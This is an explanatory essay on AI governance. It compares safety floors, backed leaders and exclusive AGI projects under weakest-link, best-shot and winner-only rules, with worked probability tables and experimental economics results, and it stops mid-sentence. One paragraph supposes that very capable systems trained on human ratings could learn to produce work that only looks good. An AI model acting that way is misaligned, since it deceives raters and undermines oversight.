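# Raising the safety floor or concentrating effort in one project: which response to AI risk fits which risk structure

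## How the safety efforts of many developers combine into one outcome

Companies in several countries are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. People who fear that AGI could cause a catastrophe have proposed two remedies. One is to hold every developer to a minimum safety standard. The other is to put money, talent and computing power into a single project, in the hope that one careful, well-equipped team will succeed where many competitors would fail.

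The better remedy depends on the aggregation rule, which is how the safety efforts of many developers combine into one outcome for everyone. If one careless developer can cause a disaster for everyone, the others' precautions may make little difference. Careless developers may hardly matter, though, if one successful developer can protect everyone.

Economists have studied this problem in the theory of public goods. A public good is something that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others, and that nobody can be excluded from enjoying. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a March 2025 report by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives a stable climate, the eradication of a disease and a low risk of world war as examples, and examines how far AI safety belongs with them.

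### Sum, minimum and maximum

Economists long assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what people contribute. In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer argued that the amount can instead be determined by the smallest contribution, which he called the weakest-link rule, or by the largest, which he called the best-shot rule.

A walled city makes the difference easy to see. In the version that the economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, uses to introduce the subject, the city may have one wall whose strength depends on the total work of its builders. Or the wall may vary in height, so that the defence is only as good as the lowest stretch. Or there may be several walls, of which only the highest matters. If x₁, x₂ and so on stand for the efforts of the builders, the three cases are

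- total effort: F = x₁ + x₂ + …
- weakest link: F = min(x₁, x₂, …)
- best shot: F = max(x₁, x₂, …)

and the probability that the city holds out, P(F), rises with F. The function P only turns effort into a chance of success. All the combining happens in F.

Suppose three developers put 3, 6 and 9 units of effort into safety. The sum is 18, the minimum 3 and the maximum 9. One more unit from the middle developer raises the sum to 19 but leaves the minimum and maximum unchanged. That unit would improve the outcome under a weakest-link rule, which counts only the minimum, if it came from the developer at 3, and under a best-shot rule, which counts only the maximum, if it came from the developer at 9. Sandler (2006), who traced Hirshleifer's idea through defence economics, found that different rules can have "profoundly different" implications for how allies share burdens, fight terrorism and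 curb the spread of weapons.

### The lowest dyke

Hirshleifer illustrated the weakest-link rule with a low-lying island called Anarchia, an example that Brooks retells and then attacks in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. Each inhabitant builds a dyke along his own piece of coast. When the sea rises, it comes in over the lowest dyke and floods the whole island, so the lowest dyke determines everyone's protection and any effort spent building higher is wasted. Economists have since added the examples of a convoy that sails at the speed of its slowest ship and a pretty village that one eyesore spoils. *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks* gives the examples of power grids and oil pipelines, where the failure of a single component may disable the network.

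Blomquist and colleagues compare AI safety to disease control. An outbreak begins in one place and crosses borders, so surveillance has to cover the whole world. Eradication is the extreme case. As long as smallpox circulated in a few countries, it could return to all the others, so the campaign had to continue until every country was free of it.

AI risk is often easier to describe with probabilities than with the heights of dykes. The weakest-link rule then applies when one failure anywhere is enough for catastrophe. This differs slightly from the island example, where building a dyke higher than the lowest one adds nothing to anyone's safety. A careful AI developer can still fail, so its precautions keep some value even when a careless rival is the bigger danger.

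Brooks objects to the island story that an islander can build a dyke around all of his own land, including the side that faces his neighbour. The objection carries over to AI rather well. Brooks imagines a square island that two residents split down the middle. Each has a coastline of two side-lengths (one full side and two halves), so a shared ring around the island takes four. A resident who wants protection regardless of what his neighbour does must add an inner dyke, for a total of three. His neighbour can then use the inner dyke too and needs only two more. Separate protection is wasteful, since it takes five side-lengths of dyke where joint protection takes four, but it works, and it allows the two residents to have different levels of safety.

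The weakest-link rule applies in full only where people cannot protect themselves from one another's failures. A country that could shield its own power stations, hospitals and laboratories from an AI system built abroad would contribute more than its share to a common defence, but a foreign developer's carelessness would not determine its safety. Countries would have much less scope to shield themselves from a system that could copy itself across the internet or help someone make a pathogen.

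Many real cases lie in between. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, study "weaker-link" and "better-shot" goods, where the lowest or the highest contribution counts most but the others count too. Their examples include disease control and dyke building, which are also the two standard illustrations of the pure weakest-link rule. Disease control fits the weaker-link description because a country can gain some protection by vaccinating its own people while the virus still circulates elsewhere. Someone who calls AI safety a weakest-link problem may therefore mean that the lowest contribution alone determines the outcome, or only that it counts most.

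### One interception is enough

Econ Focus' *Asteroid Defense and Types of Public Goods* (2015) uses asteroid defence as its best-shot case. In 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres across exploded above Russia. The blast hurt up to 1,500 people and damaged thousands of buildings across six cities. A spacecraft that reaches such an asteroid early enough only has to change the asteroid's course slightly to make it miss the Earth. If one country manages this, everybody is safe, however many other countries failed or never tried.

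Research can work in a similar way. *Top guns may not fire* (Chowdhury, Lee and Sheremeta, 2013) gives the example of firms that pool their research in a joint venture. If one member produces a high-quality innovation, all the members benefit and the lesser innovations become obsolete.

Missile defence is another popular illustration, but the rule that applies depends on the number of warheads. If several batteries around a city fire at one incoming warhead, a single hit saves the city, so only the best shot counts. If ten warheads come in, one hit is still enough to stop each of them, but the city is destroyed if even one gets through, so the defence as a whole now has a weakest link. Varian notes that many systems mix the rules. AI could easily be one of them, because a single good defence might stop any particular attack while the world still needed a defence against every kind.

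A technology can look like a best shot for everyone but turn out to be one only for its owner. In *SDI, NATO, and the Social Composition Function*, Dutheil de la Rochère, Josselin and Rocaboy (2014) studied the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s. Before the programme, the contributions of the NATO allies combined roughly as a sum. Using data from 1970 to 1990, they tested whether it had moved the alliance towards a best-shot rule and found no such break. In their account, the programme was a public good for the United States but not for NATO as a whole. The result concerns one programme in one alliance, so it is limited as direct evidence about AI.

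Under the best-shot rule, the most successful AI developer determines the outcome or, in terms of chances, one success anywhere protects everyone. That success might be a safety technique that every developer could adopt, much as the members of a joint venture all use the best invention. Or it might be a decisive defensive action, in which one actor with advanced AI protects everyone from dangerous AI built by others. This is far more demanding, because a technique helps only if the other developers adopt it, while a decisive defensive action would have to work even if they did not.

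Even when only the best result counts and the second-best adds nothing, a spare attempt can be useful, because nobody knows in advance which attempt will succeed, and the spare may succeed where the favourite fails.

### When only the winner's safety counts

Arguments about AI races often use a winner-only rule instead of a minimum or maximum. Under this rule, the outcome depends only on the safety efforts of the first developer to reach AGI. The rule assumes that only this developer will have a system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and that its lead then puts the others out of contention.

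If the three developers at 3, 6 and 9 from the earlier example are racing, the world gets the winner's level of safety. That is 3 if the least careful developer wins, as under a weakest-link rule, and 9 if the most careful one wins, as under a best-shot rule. There is some reason to worry that a less careful developer will win, because precautions take time and money that a less careful rival can spend on speed.

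The seriousness of the worry depends partly on the safety-performance tradeoff, meaning how much making a system more capable increases the resources needed to keep it safe. A developer can push ahead and stay safe with about the same resources as before if the tradeoff is mild, but when it is steep, each step towards the lead makes the next precaution more demanding and more tempting to skip.

### Floors, projects and laggards

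A safety floor is a minimum level of safety that every developer in scope must meet. Suppose three developers have safety levels of 3, 6 and 9. With a floor of 5, the developer at 3 has to improve, which raises the lowest level to 5, and the other two can carry on as they were. If the developer at 3 works in a country the floor doesn't cover, the lowest level stays at 3.

"A single project" can mean either an exclusive project or a backed leader. An exclusive project builds the most advanced AI alone, after all the others have merged into it or governments have barred them. A backed leader receives extra resources while the others carry on. People confuse the two, but arguments for one often fail for the other. An exclusive project could end a race because it would have no rivals, whereas a backed leader's rivals may well speed up when they see its extra funding. But if the argument is that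 a well-funded team is more likely to make a breakthrough, backing a leader is enough, and the other projects can stay open.

The word "laggard" is also ambiguous. A safety laggard is a developer with the weakest precautions, while a capability laggard is a developer whose models are behind the most capable ones. A developer can be one without being the other. For example, the company with the best models in the world may have the weakest precautions. Anyone who proposes to "help the laggards" should therefore say which kind they mean. Improving a safety laggard's testing and security raises the minimum level of safety across developers. Giving a capability laggard better models may do nothing for safety, and if its precautions are also poor, it adds another dangerous system.

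### The usual match between rule and strategy

Blomquist and colleagues describe the usual way of matching strategies to rules. They suggest that different parts of AI safety work may follow different rules, and do not claim that AI safety as a whole follows one.

| Rule | What they suggest for AI | Their comparison or examples |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate effort (the sum) | Broad participation in developing safety assessment standards | Regulation of aerosols and CFCs, which needed both producing and consuming countries |
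| Weakest link | Basic safety capabilities and monitoring in every jurisdiction that develops or deploys AI | Global disease surveillance |
| Best shot | Resources concentrated on key technical problems, with the solutions distributed globally | Advances in formal verification (mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified) or in robustness |

This scheme lists standards mainly under the sum, where the danger is that developers move to countries with lighter rules. But a standard that binds everyone is also the obvious way to deliver the basic capabilities that the weakest-link row calls for, and most people pair standards with that row. The best-shot row differs more from the popular version, because Blomquist and colleagues have in mind concentrated work on technical problems, with results that everyone can use, not a single project to build AGI.

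Distributing the solutions may be the hard part. Blomquist and colleagues sort safety work by how easily one can separate it from work that makes AI more capable. Testing protocols, incident response and shutdown mechanisms are fairly easy to separate, but alignment research (on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and methods for supervising very capable systems are not. The first group looks a lot like the contents of a safety floor, while a breakthrough seems more likely to come from the second. If that is right, a country could share what a safety floor requires with its rivals at little risk, but would hesitate to share a breakthrough, because the same knowledge might make their AI more capable.

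The match between rule and strategy is also incomplete, because it treats the number of developers as fixed. An exclusive project can reduce weakest-link risk by leaving only one developer that could fail, and many separate attempts can reduce best-shot risk by providing more chances at the one success needed.

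## What each strategy gains under each rule, worked in numbers

An exclusive project shuts down both dangerous and promising developers. Telling which effect is larger, and how the result compares with a safety floor or a backed leader, requires estimating each developer's probability of failure or success and combining these estimates with the formula for each aggregation rule. In the simplest weakest-link and best-shot formulas, developers are independent, meaning that one developer's failure or success doesn't change the probability of another's.

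### A formula for each rule

Let p₁ be the chance that developer 1 causes a catastrophe, p₂ the chance that developer 2 does, and so on. Under the weakest-link rule the world is safe only if every developer avoids catastrophe, so their chances of avoiding it multiply:

P(safe) = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Two developers with a risk of 10% each leave the world safe with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. A third such developer lowers this to 73%.

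For the best-shot rule, let s₁ be the chance that developer 1 achieves something that protects everyone, and likewise for the others. The world goes unprotected only if all of them fall short:

P(protected) = 1 − (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₙ)

Two developers with a 10% chance each give a 19% chance of protection, and a third raises it to 27%.

Under the winner-only rule a single developer's risk will count, but nobody knows in advance whose. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the developers' chances of winning, which add up to 100%, the world's safety is a weighted average:

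P(safe) = w₁ × (1 − p₁) + w₂ × (1 − p₂) + … + wₙ × (1 − pₙ)

Engineers have long used the first two formulas. A series system stops when any part fails, and a parallel system runs as long as any part works. *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (Szajowski and Średnicka, 2021) calculates both for the same three parts, which are 95%, 99% and 96% reliable. The system works 90.3% of the time in series, less than its least reliable part, and 99.998% of the time in parallel.

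*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) applies the weakest-link and winner-only formulas to AI developers who divide their computing power between safety and performance. It measures each developer's safety as the odds against a disaster, so odds of 19 to 1 mean a 5% risk. In the model, a developer's chance of winning equals its share of all developers' total performance.

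### Five invented developers

Take five developers, A to E, with invented chances of causing a catastrophe and of protecting everyone.

| Developer | Chance of causing catastrophe (p) | Chance of protecting everyone (s) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 20% |
| B | 5% | 10% |
| C | 10% | 5% |
| D | 20% | 1% |
| E | 40% | 1% |

A has the best chance of protecting everyone and is as careful as anyone. E is the least careful. In reality the most capable developer may not be the most careful, but this arrangement fairly tests the strategy of backing a leader.

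Suppose a safety floor caps every developer's p at 10% and raises every s to at least 5%. Only D and E have to change. A backed leader is A with enough extra resources to cut its p to 1% and raise its s to 50%, while the other four continue unchanged. An exclusive project could turn out well or badly, so it has two versions. The competent version has a p of 5% and an s of 50%, and the poor version has E's p of 40% and A's original s of 20%.

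In the winner-only figures, every developer has the same chance of winning unless a leader is backed, in which case the leader wins 80% of the time and each rival wins 5%.

| Strategy | Weakest-link: safe | Best-shot: protected | Winner-only: safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 39.0% | 33.0% | 84.0% |
| Safety floor | 65.8% | 38.3% | 92.0% |
| Backed leader | 40.6% | 58.1% | 95.5% |
| Competent exclusive project | 95.0% | 50.0% | 95.0% |
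| Poor exclusive project | 60.0% | 20.0% | 60.0% |

These calculations assume that each strategy does what its supporters hope and that nobody else reacts to it. The comparison with a best-shot world also assumes that going unprotected is as bad as a catastrophe. Someone who thinks an unprotected world might avoid catastrophe should give the best-shot column less weight.

### Why removing links beats strengthening them

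With no change, the weakest-link figure is 39%, far below the 60% that E's risk alone would give. The formula multiplies the projects' chances together, so adding more projects lowers the result, as does carelessness in any one of them. A, B and C each look fairly safe, but together they already bring the world's chance down to 81%.

E is still the best place to start. Cutting E's risk by one percentage point, from 40% to 39%, raises the world's chance of staying safe by 0.65 points, while the same cut for A raises it by 0.41. The gain equals the one-point cut multiplied by the chance that the other four developers all stay safe. That chance is lower for A because the other four include E, the least careful developer, so an improvement at A is often wasted when E fails anyway.

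Reliability theorists call this multiplier a part's Birnbaum importance, and in a series system it is always highest for the least reliable part. In the engineering example from Szajowski and Średnicka, the part with 95% reliability has an importance of 0.95, and the part with 99% reliability has an importance of 0.91.

Under the weakest-link rule, the advantage of working on E rather than A may be much larger than the difference between 0.65 and 0.41. Those figures compare equal cuts in percentage points, which are probably the wrong unit of effort, since A has only five points of risk to remove and the last few may be the hardest. If halving a developer's risk takes about the same effort anywhere, the same effort raises the world's safety from 39% to 52% when spent on E, but only to 40% when spent on A.

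This is also why the floor adds so much. Lowering only E's risk to 10% would give 58.5%, and lowering only D's to 10% would give 43.9%. A floor that reached every developer except E would therefore add five points instead of 27. Backing A adds less than two points, even though it cuts A's risk by four-fifths.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds a similar pattern in a model where three labs race and a catastrophe at any of them destroys what all of them have at stake. The combined risk at racing speed is 75%, a number Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If one lab cuts capability research from 50% of its computing power to 0.06%, the combined risk falls only to 57%. A common rule that holds all three labs to 0.06% lowers the risk to 6%.

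Most of that gap follows from the weakest-link formula. Three equal labs with a combined risk of 75% have a risk of about 37% each. The restrained lab's own risk drops to about 2%, but the combined risk would still be 61% if the other two did not react. The last four points come from the rivals slowing down from 50% to 35%. Gan's rule limits speed and does not set a minimum level of safety, but it binds every lab, as a safety floor would, and that is the similarity that matters here. The inputs are illustrative.

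The exclusive project does better still. The competent version, at 95% safety, is no more careful than A and B already are, and its advantage comes entirely from having no rivals that could fail. Even the poor version, at 60%, is safer under this rule than leaving the five developers alone. It is as careless as E, but adding the other four developers to E can only add risk.

To match the competent exclusive project's 95% chance of a safe outcome, a floor would have to hold all five developers to a risk of about 1% each. Holding them to 5% each gives only 77%. When the risks are small, the total is roughly the number of developers multiplied by the risk of each, so each of the five can carry only about a fifth of the risk of a single developer.

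Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines proposals to centralise Western AGI development. The limit to Western projects matters in a weakest-link world, because the calculation above assumes that the exclusive project closes every rival. If one hidden or foreign developer as risky as E carried on, the competent project's 95% would fall to 57%, below the floor's 65.8%. A remaining rival with a risk of about 31% would make the two strategies equal. But competition may make each developer less careful, in which case closing some rivals would also reduce the risk from the rest.

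### Why spare attempts are worth keeping

Under the best-shot rule, backing the leader gives the highest chance of success, at 58.1% against 33% for no change. The competent exclusive project has a 50% chance, the same as the backed leader on its own, which is eight points below the total for backing the leader. The difference comes from B, C, D and E, at least one of which succeeds in 16% of the cases where the leader fails.

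An exclusive project could make up the difference if absorbing its rivals' researchers and computing power raised its own chance from 50% to 58%. That is possible, particularly if a breakthrough needs more computing power than any one developer has, but this requires an extra assumption about the benefits of scale.

The ranking of small improvements is now reversed. Adding one point to A's chance of success raises the world's chance by 0.84 points, while adding one to E's raises it by 0.68. An improvement at E is more likely to be redundant, because A may succeed anyway. Szajowski and Średnicka's parallel system has the same ordering, with an importance of 0.002 for the 99% part and 0.0004 for the 95% part. Both values are tiny because their system hardly ever fails. In the AI example, the world is more likely than not to go unprotected, so an extra point of success is useful almost anywhere.

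Drug development shows how many attempts a best-shot strategy can need when each is unlikely to succeed. *Improving the odds of drug development success through human genomics* estimates that a programme aimed at a new biological target has about a 2% chance of producing a licensed drug. By the best-shot formula, a 90% chance of at least one success requires 114 independent programmes. Companies started 1,120 drug programmes for Alzheimer's disease alone between 1995 and 2014. If each attempt had a 50% chance, four would be enough. The case for keeping many AI projects open therefore looks strongest to people who think any single project is unlikely to succeed.

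The floor adds only about five points under this rule, all from raising the s of D and E from 1% to 5%. That estimate is generous, because a minimum standard for testing and security need not make a developer better at protecting the rest of the world. If the floor improved only precautions, the figure would stay at 33%.

### Who is likely to win

The chance of a safe outcome is much higher under the winner-only rule, because only the winner's risk counts. If each of the five developers has a one-in-five chance of winning, the chance of a safe outcome is 84%. Cutting any one developer's risk by a percentage point therefore raises the chance of a safe outcome by a fifth of a point.

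Assuming equal odds hides the danger that a careless developer will win. Suppose E wins 60% of the time and the others 10% each. With no change, safety falls from 84% to 72%. With the floor, it falls only from 92% to 91%, because the floor has removed most of the difference between a careful winner and a careless one.

Backing a leader changes the odds of who wins, so its value depends on how far those odds move. If the backed leader wins 80% of the time, the world is safe 95.5% of the time. Backing the leader beats raising the floor as long as the leader wins more than about 61% of the time, with the remaining chances split equally among the rivals. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, a developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance, so an 80% chance against four equal rivals requires sixteen times the performance of each, which a modest grant would not buy.

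The rule also affects which developer should get a subsidy when all developers can respond to it. Jensen and colleagues compare two developers, one of which is better at turning computing power into performance. Under the winner-only rule, subsidizing the more productive developer is better for safety than giving the same subsidy to its rival, unless higher performance itself makes safety much cheaper. Under the weakest-link rule, this holds only if the safety-performance tradeoff is steep enough. When the tradeoff is mild, helping the leader widens the gap and pushes the other developer to cut corners, which can cause the catastrophe under this rule.

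They find a similar split when the developers disagree about how hard safety is. If one developer thinks safety is far harder to achieve than the other does, subsidising the more worried developer is always better under the winner-only rule, once the disagreement is large enough. This is not always true under the weakest-link rule. These results come from solving the model numerically at many sets of values, so they are not proven to hold at others. They suggest that the backed leader's 40.6% in the weakest-link column could be too high, because that figure assumes the four rivals' risks stay the same.

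### Choosing without knowing the rule

Anyone choosing now doesn't know which rule holds. The simplest way to handle this is to give each rule a probability and average the results, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose the only candidates are weakest-link and best-shot, and call the probability of weakest-link v. The floor's expected result is then 65.8v + 38.3(1 − v), and the backed leader's is 40.6v + 58.1(1 − v).

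If the weakest-link rule holds, raising the floor is better by 25.2 points. If the best-shot rule holds, backing the leader is better by 19.8. The two strategies are equal in expectation for someone who puts the probability of the weakest-link rule, v, at 19.8 ÷ (25.2 + 19.8), or about 44%. Raising the floor is the better choice at higher values of v, and backing the leader is better at lower ones.

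The figure of 44% depends heavily on what each strategy can deliver:

| Change to the example | Floor is better once weakest-link is more likely than |
|---|---|
| None | 44% |
| Floor improves precautions but not anyone's s | 50% |
| Floor brings p down only to 20% | 64% |
| Backing raises the leader's s only to 30% | 11% |

Two people who agree about the aggregation rule could therefore still disagree about the strategy, because one expects regulators to be ineffective or the other expects extra funding to achieve little. The choice is easier if the alternative to weakest-link is the winner-only rule. Under that rule, backing the leader beats raising the floor by only 3.5 points, so raising the floor is the better bet once the probability of weakest-link reaches about 12%.

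The competent exclusive project does better than the floor under both rules, and better than the backed leader if the weakest-link rule is more than about 13% likely to apply. On these numbers, if such a project were available, the choice between a floor and a backed leader would hardly matter.

But a government that merges its AI companies can't guarantee that the resulting project will be competent, and with no rivals left, safety depends entirely on that project's quality. Let c be the chance that it is competent. Under the weakest-link rule, its expected safety is 60% + 35c, which exceeds the floor's 65.8% once c is above about 17%. Under the best-shot rule, its chance of protecting everyone is 20% + 30c, which exceeds the floor's 38.3% only if c is above 61%, and stays below the backed leader's chance even if the project is certain to be competent. For someone who thinks the two rules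 equally likely, the exclusive project is better than a floor if c is above 37%.

These thresholds reverse the usual match between rule and strategy. An exclusive project faces its highest threshold under the best-shot rule. Under the weakest-link rule, even a rather doubtful project would do better than a safety floor, provided it really was the only one.

### When developers fail or succeed together

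Independence is a strong assumption for companies that hire from the same pool of researchers, train similar systems and read one another's papers. At the other extreme, their failures overlap as much as possible. In 100 possible worlds ranked by how hard it is to make AI safe, A and B fail in the hardest 5, C in the hardest 10, D in the hardest 20 and E in the hardest 40. Each developer's risk is the same as before, but whenever A fails, all the others fail too. The world is then safe in 60 of the 100, and only E's risk matters.

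Successes can coincide in the same way, so that A succeeds whenever B, C, D or E would have succeeded. The chance of protection is then 20%, the same as A's chance alone.

| Strategy | Weakest-link, independent | Weakest-link, coinciding | Best-shot, independent | Best-shot, coinciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 39.0% | 60% | 33.0% | 20% |
| Safety floor | 65.8% | 90% | 38.3% | 20% |
| Backed leader | 40.6% | 60% | 58.1% | 50% |
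| Competent exclusive project | 95.0% | 95% | 50.0% | 50% |
| Poor exclusive project | 60.0% | 60% | 20.0% | 20% |

Coinciding outcomes help under the weakest-link rule and hurt under the best-shot rule. If any failure is fatal, fewer worlds are lost when the failures fall in the same ones, but if any success is enough, extra successes in the same world add nothing.

The strict minimum and maximum also return in this case, which changes how the number of developers matters. Varian shows that, under the strict weakest-link rule, adding identical people leaves a system's reliability unchanged, but adding people who differ in how burdensome they find effort tends to reduce it, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds effort very burdensome. If failures coincided completely, a sixth developer as careful as A would do no harm, but one worse than E would lower everyone's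 safety.

When failures coincide, the exclusive project loses most of its advantage in a weakest-link world. It beats the floor by five points, compared with 29 when failures are independent, because the floor's four extra developers add almost nothing to the danger. A five-point reduction in the risk of catastrophe is still a great deal, but a government would have to weigh it against everything else that closing an industry involves. In a best-shot world, the backed leader loses its advantage over the exclusive project. Both give 50%, because the extra attempts are redundant.

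The choice between a floor and a backed leader changes much less. Under complete coincidence, the floor is 30 points better in a weakest-link world and the backed leader is 30 points better in a best-shot world, so the break-even probability moves from 44% to 50%. How strongly developers' outcomes are correlated therefore matters little when choosing between a floor and a backed leader, but it does matter when deciding whether to close the other projects.

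Most cases probably fall between full independence and perfect correlation, and even a weak correlation deserves attention. *Can Financial Economics Cure Cancer?* proposes funding 150 drug programmes at once, which would give a 98% chance of at least three successes if they were independent. The essay warns against relying on that assumption, citing the subprime mortgages of 2008, where correlation produced losses that nobody had anticipated.

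Safeguards inside a single AI system have the same problem. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten safeguards. Each fails 10% of the time, and any one that works is enough to prevent disaster. If they fail independently, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If they always fail together, the risk is 10%, and nine of the safeguards are useless. Dung and Mai then examine seven alignment techniques and seven ways they could fail, and tentatively conclude that the techniques share many weaknesses. Their analysis is theoretical, and no one has measured how often the techniques would fail together in practice.

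Their examples also suggest why separate companies might share a flaw. Many developers train their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that people rate highly and so relies on the raters to recognise good work. If very capable systems learned to produce work that only looked good, every developer that relied on such ratings could be in trouble at once, however carefully each had followed the procedure.

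A flaw of this kind does not make developers' failures coincide completely, because each developer can still fail separately for other reasons. *Optimal global spending for group A Streptococcus vaccine research and development* models both kinds of failure. It gives each general approach to making a vaccine a 90% chance of being workable, and gives each project its own chance of success if its approach is workable. However many projects try the same approach, the chance that at least one succeeds cannot exceed 90%. With two approaches, each with an independent 90% chance of being workable, the ceiling rises to 99%.

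To apply the same calculation to AI, suppose there is a 20% chance that all developers share a fatal flaw, on top of the separate risks in the example. This multiplies every weakest-link figure by 0.8, giving 31% for no change, 53% for the floor and 76% for the competent exclusive project. The gaps shrink, but the order stays the same because the flaw is equally likely whichever strategy governments choose. A flaw that ruled out success for everyone would scale down the best-shot figures in the same way.

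The ranking can change only if a strategy affects the flaw. Suppose the chance of a shared flaw is 40%, and a floor requiring developers to test for it would cut that chance to 10%, while an exclusive project would not change it. The floor would then give 59% and the competent exclusive project 57%. An exclusive project that used its freedom from competition to find and fix the flaw would gain in the same way.

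A floor could also make matters worse if it led every developer to rely on one official test that missed something important. In the example, this shared flaw would cancel the floor's whole gain under the weakest-link rule if its probability were about 41%. A much less likely flaw could still do damage, which is a reason to let developers meet a standard by different methods.

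## Who contributes and who free-rides under each rule

The calculations so far gave each developer a fixed level of risk. In practice, each developer chooses how much to spend on safety based partly on what it expects the others to spend. Game theorists analyse such situations by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no developer could do better by changing only its own.

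Varian works out the equilibria for people who share responsibility for one system. Each person gains v if the system works and loses c for each unit of effort, so the expected payoff is P(F) × v − c × x, where P(F) is the probability that the system works and x is the person's own effort. A person wants a more reliable system if their v is higher or their c is lower.

In a hypothetical example with two developers, A and B, the chance of safety is F ÷ (1 + F), so an F of 1 gives 50% and an F of 3 gives 75%. Each unit of effort costs 1. A values safety at 16 and B values it at 4. A would choose 3 units of effort if its effort alone determined the outcome, and B would choose 1 in the same position.

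### Matching the least careful developer

Under the strict weakest-link rule, A's second and third units don't improve safety if B stops at 1, so A also stops at 1 and the chance of safety is 50%. In Varian's model, the person with the lowest benefit-cost ratio sets the limit for everyone.

That is the best they can do, but every common level of effort from 0 to 1 is an equilibrium. For example, if A expects B to make no effort, A makes none either, and B reasons the same way.

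Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, uses a smaller game, a version of Rousseau's stag hunt, to show the problem. In the stag hunt, hunters catch a stag only if all cooperate, but each can catch rabbits alone. In Crawford's version, each player chooses an effort of 1 or 2 and receives twice the lowest effort in the group, minus their own.

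| Payoff to one player | All the others choose 2 | At least one other chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Choose 1 | 1 | 1 |

Nobody gains by free-riding here, because a player who drops to 1 when the others choose 2 halves their own payoff. But a player who chooses 2 when nobody else does gets nothing, so players have to trust each other. Choosing 2 is worthwhile only if the chance that all the others do the same is above 50%.

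That requirement grows quickly with group size. A player with one partner needs to be 50% confident in that partner. With four others who decide independently, the player needs to be 84% confident in each, and with fifteen others, 95%.

Moving in sequence can solve the problem. Varian shows that if one person moves first and the other sees the move, only the highest of the weakest-link equilibria survives, because the first mover knows the second will match. By the same logic, a voluntary AI safety standard can hold if each developer can see that the others comply. A developer could open its testing to outside inspection first and expect its rivals to follow, but only as far as the least interested rival wants to go. In the example, that is 1 unit, even though A would prefer 3.

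Developers have less reason to match a rival's low effort when safety depends on each developer's chance of failure instead of strictly on the lowest effort. A careless rival then reduces the benefit of taking care but doesn't eliminate it, so a developer with enough at stake would still take precautions.

### Why large groups slide to the bottom

Varian treats the highest equilibrium as the likely outcome, since everyone prefers it. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, tested whether people reach it. In Crawford's description of the design, groups of 14 to 16 undergraduates chose an effort from 1 to 7, without talking, and learned only the group's lowest choice after each round. Each player earned $0.60 plus $0.20 for every unit of the lowest effort, minus $0.10 for every unit of their own. If everyone chose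 7, each earned $1.30 a round. If everyone chose 1, each earned $0.70, and a player who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 earned $0.10.

Within ten rounds, 72% of the players were choosing the lowest effort. The experimenters then made effort free, and by the fifth round 96% were choosing the highest effort, so the players evidently understood the game. After the experimenters restored the cost, 84% were choosing the lowest effort within five rounds.

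Pairs did much better with the same payoffs. When the same two people played together throughout, 90% of the players reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When the experimenters reshuffled the pairs every round, choices showed no clear trend. Having only one partner and being able to build up a record with that partner both seem to have helped.

A few leading AI companies that deal with one another for years are more like the fixed pairs, and a standard among them has a reasonable chance of working. If dozens of developers can each cause a catastrophe, the large groups are the better comparison. But AI companies can negotiate and publish what they do, whereas the students couldn't talk and saw only the lowest effort.

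### When nobody knows how much is enough

AI developers also don't know what level of precaution would prevent a catastrophe. In *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024) studied this uncertainty with students in Vienna. Each member of a group of ten could contribute any number of their 20 tokens. If the group missed a threshold, every member lost €15. Under the weakest-link rule, each member had to reach the threshold individually. Under the sum rule, only the total counted, so members who gave more could make up for those who gave less.

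In some groups, players knew that the weakest-link threshold was 15 tokens each. In others, it could be any number from 10 to 20, all equally likely. The thresholds for the sum rule were ten times as high. Players made one round of choices without communicating and another after exchanging non-binding pledges. The table gives the average chance of reaching the threshold.

| Threshold | Weakest-link, no pledges | Weakest-link, pledges | Sum, no pledges | Sum, pledges |
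|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 30% | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Uncertain | 2% | 15% | 37% | 50% |

When players knew the threshold and made pledges, the weakest-link groups did better than the sum groups. Everyone knew what to do because the target was definite, and 77% of the players contributed exactly what they had pledged.

Uncertainty about the threshold cut the chance of success from 90% to 15%, without making people less generous on average. Only 5% of players in the uncertain weakest-link groups gave nothing after the pledges, and 17% gave fewer than 15 tokens. But four of the ten groups had no chance of success because at least one member gave less than the lowest possible threshold. Even when the range was only 14 to 16 tokens, the average chance was 46%. Each condition had only eight to ten groups, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the fall from 90% to 15% is too large to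 be explained by the small number of groups.

The result gives a reason to write down a specific safety floor even when nobody can enforce it. Developers who are told only to "be careful" have to guess what the others consider careful, whereas they can all match a list of required tests. They can't learn the real threshold from the list, though, and if regulators set the floor too low, developers may all adopt precautions that fail.

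### One pays and the rest wait

Under the best-shot rule, A can provide 3 units whatever B does, and B then has no reason to add anything. A's effort alone gives the world a 75% chance of safety. In Varian's model, the provider is the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost.

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested whether people behave like this. In their best-shot game, as *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* recounts it, two players could each contribute nothing, $1.64, $3.28, $4.10 or $6.50. The larger contribution determined a benefit that both received. A contribution of $3.28 brought each player $3.70, for example, and that was the most profitable amount for someone paying alone. With the choice reduced to $3.28 or nothing, the payoffs are:

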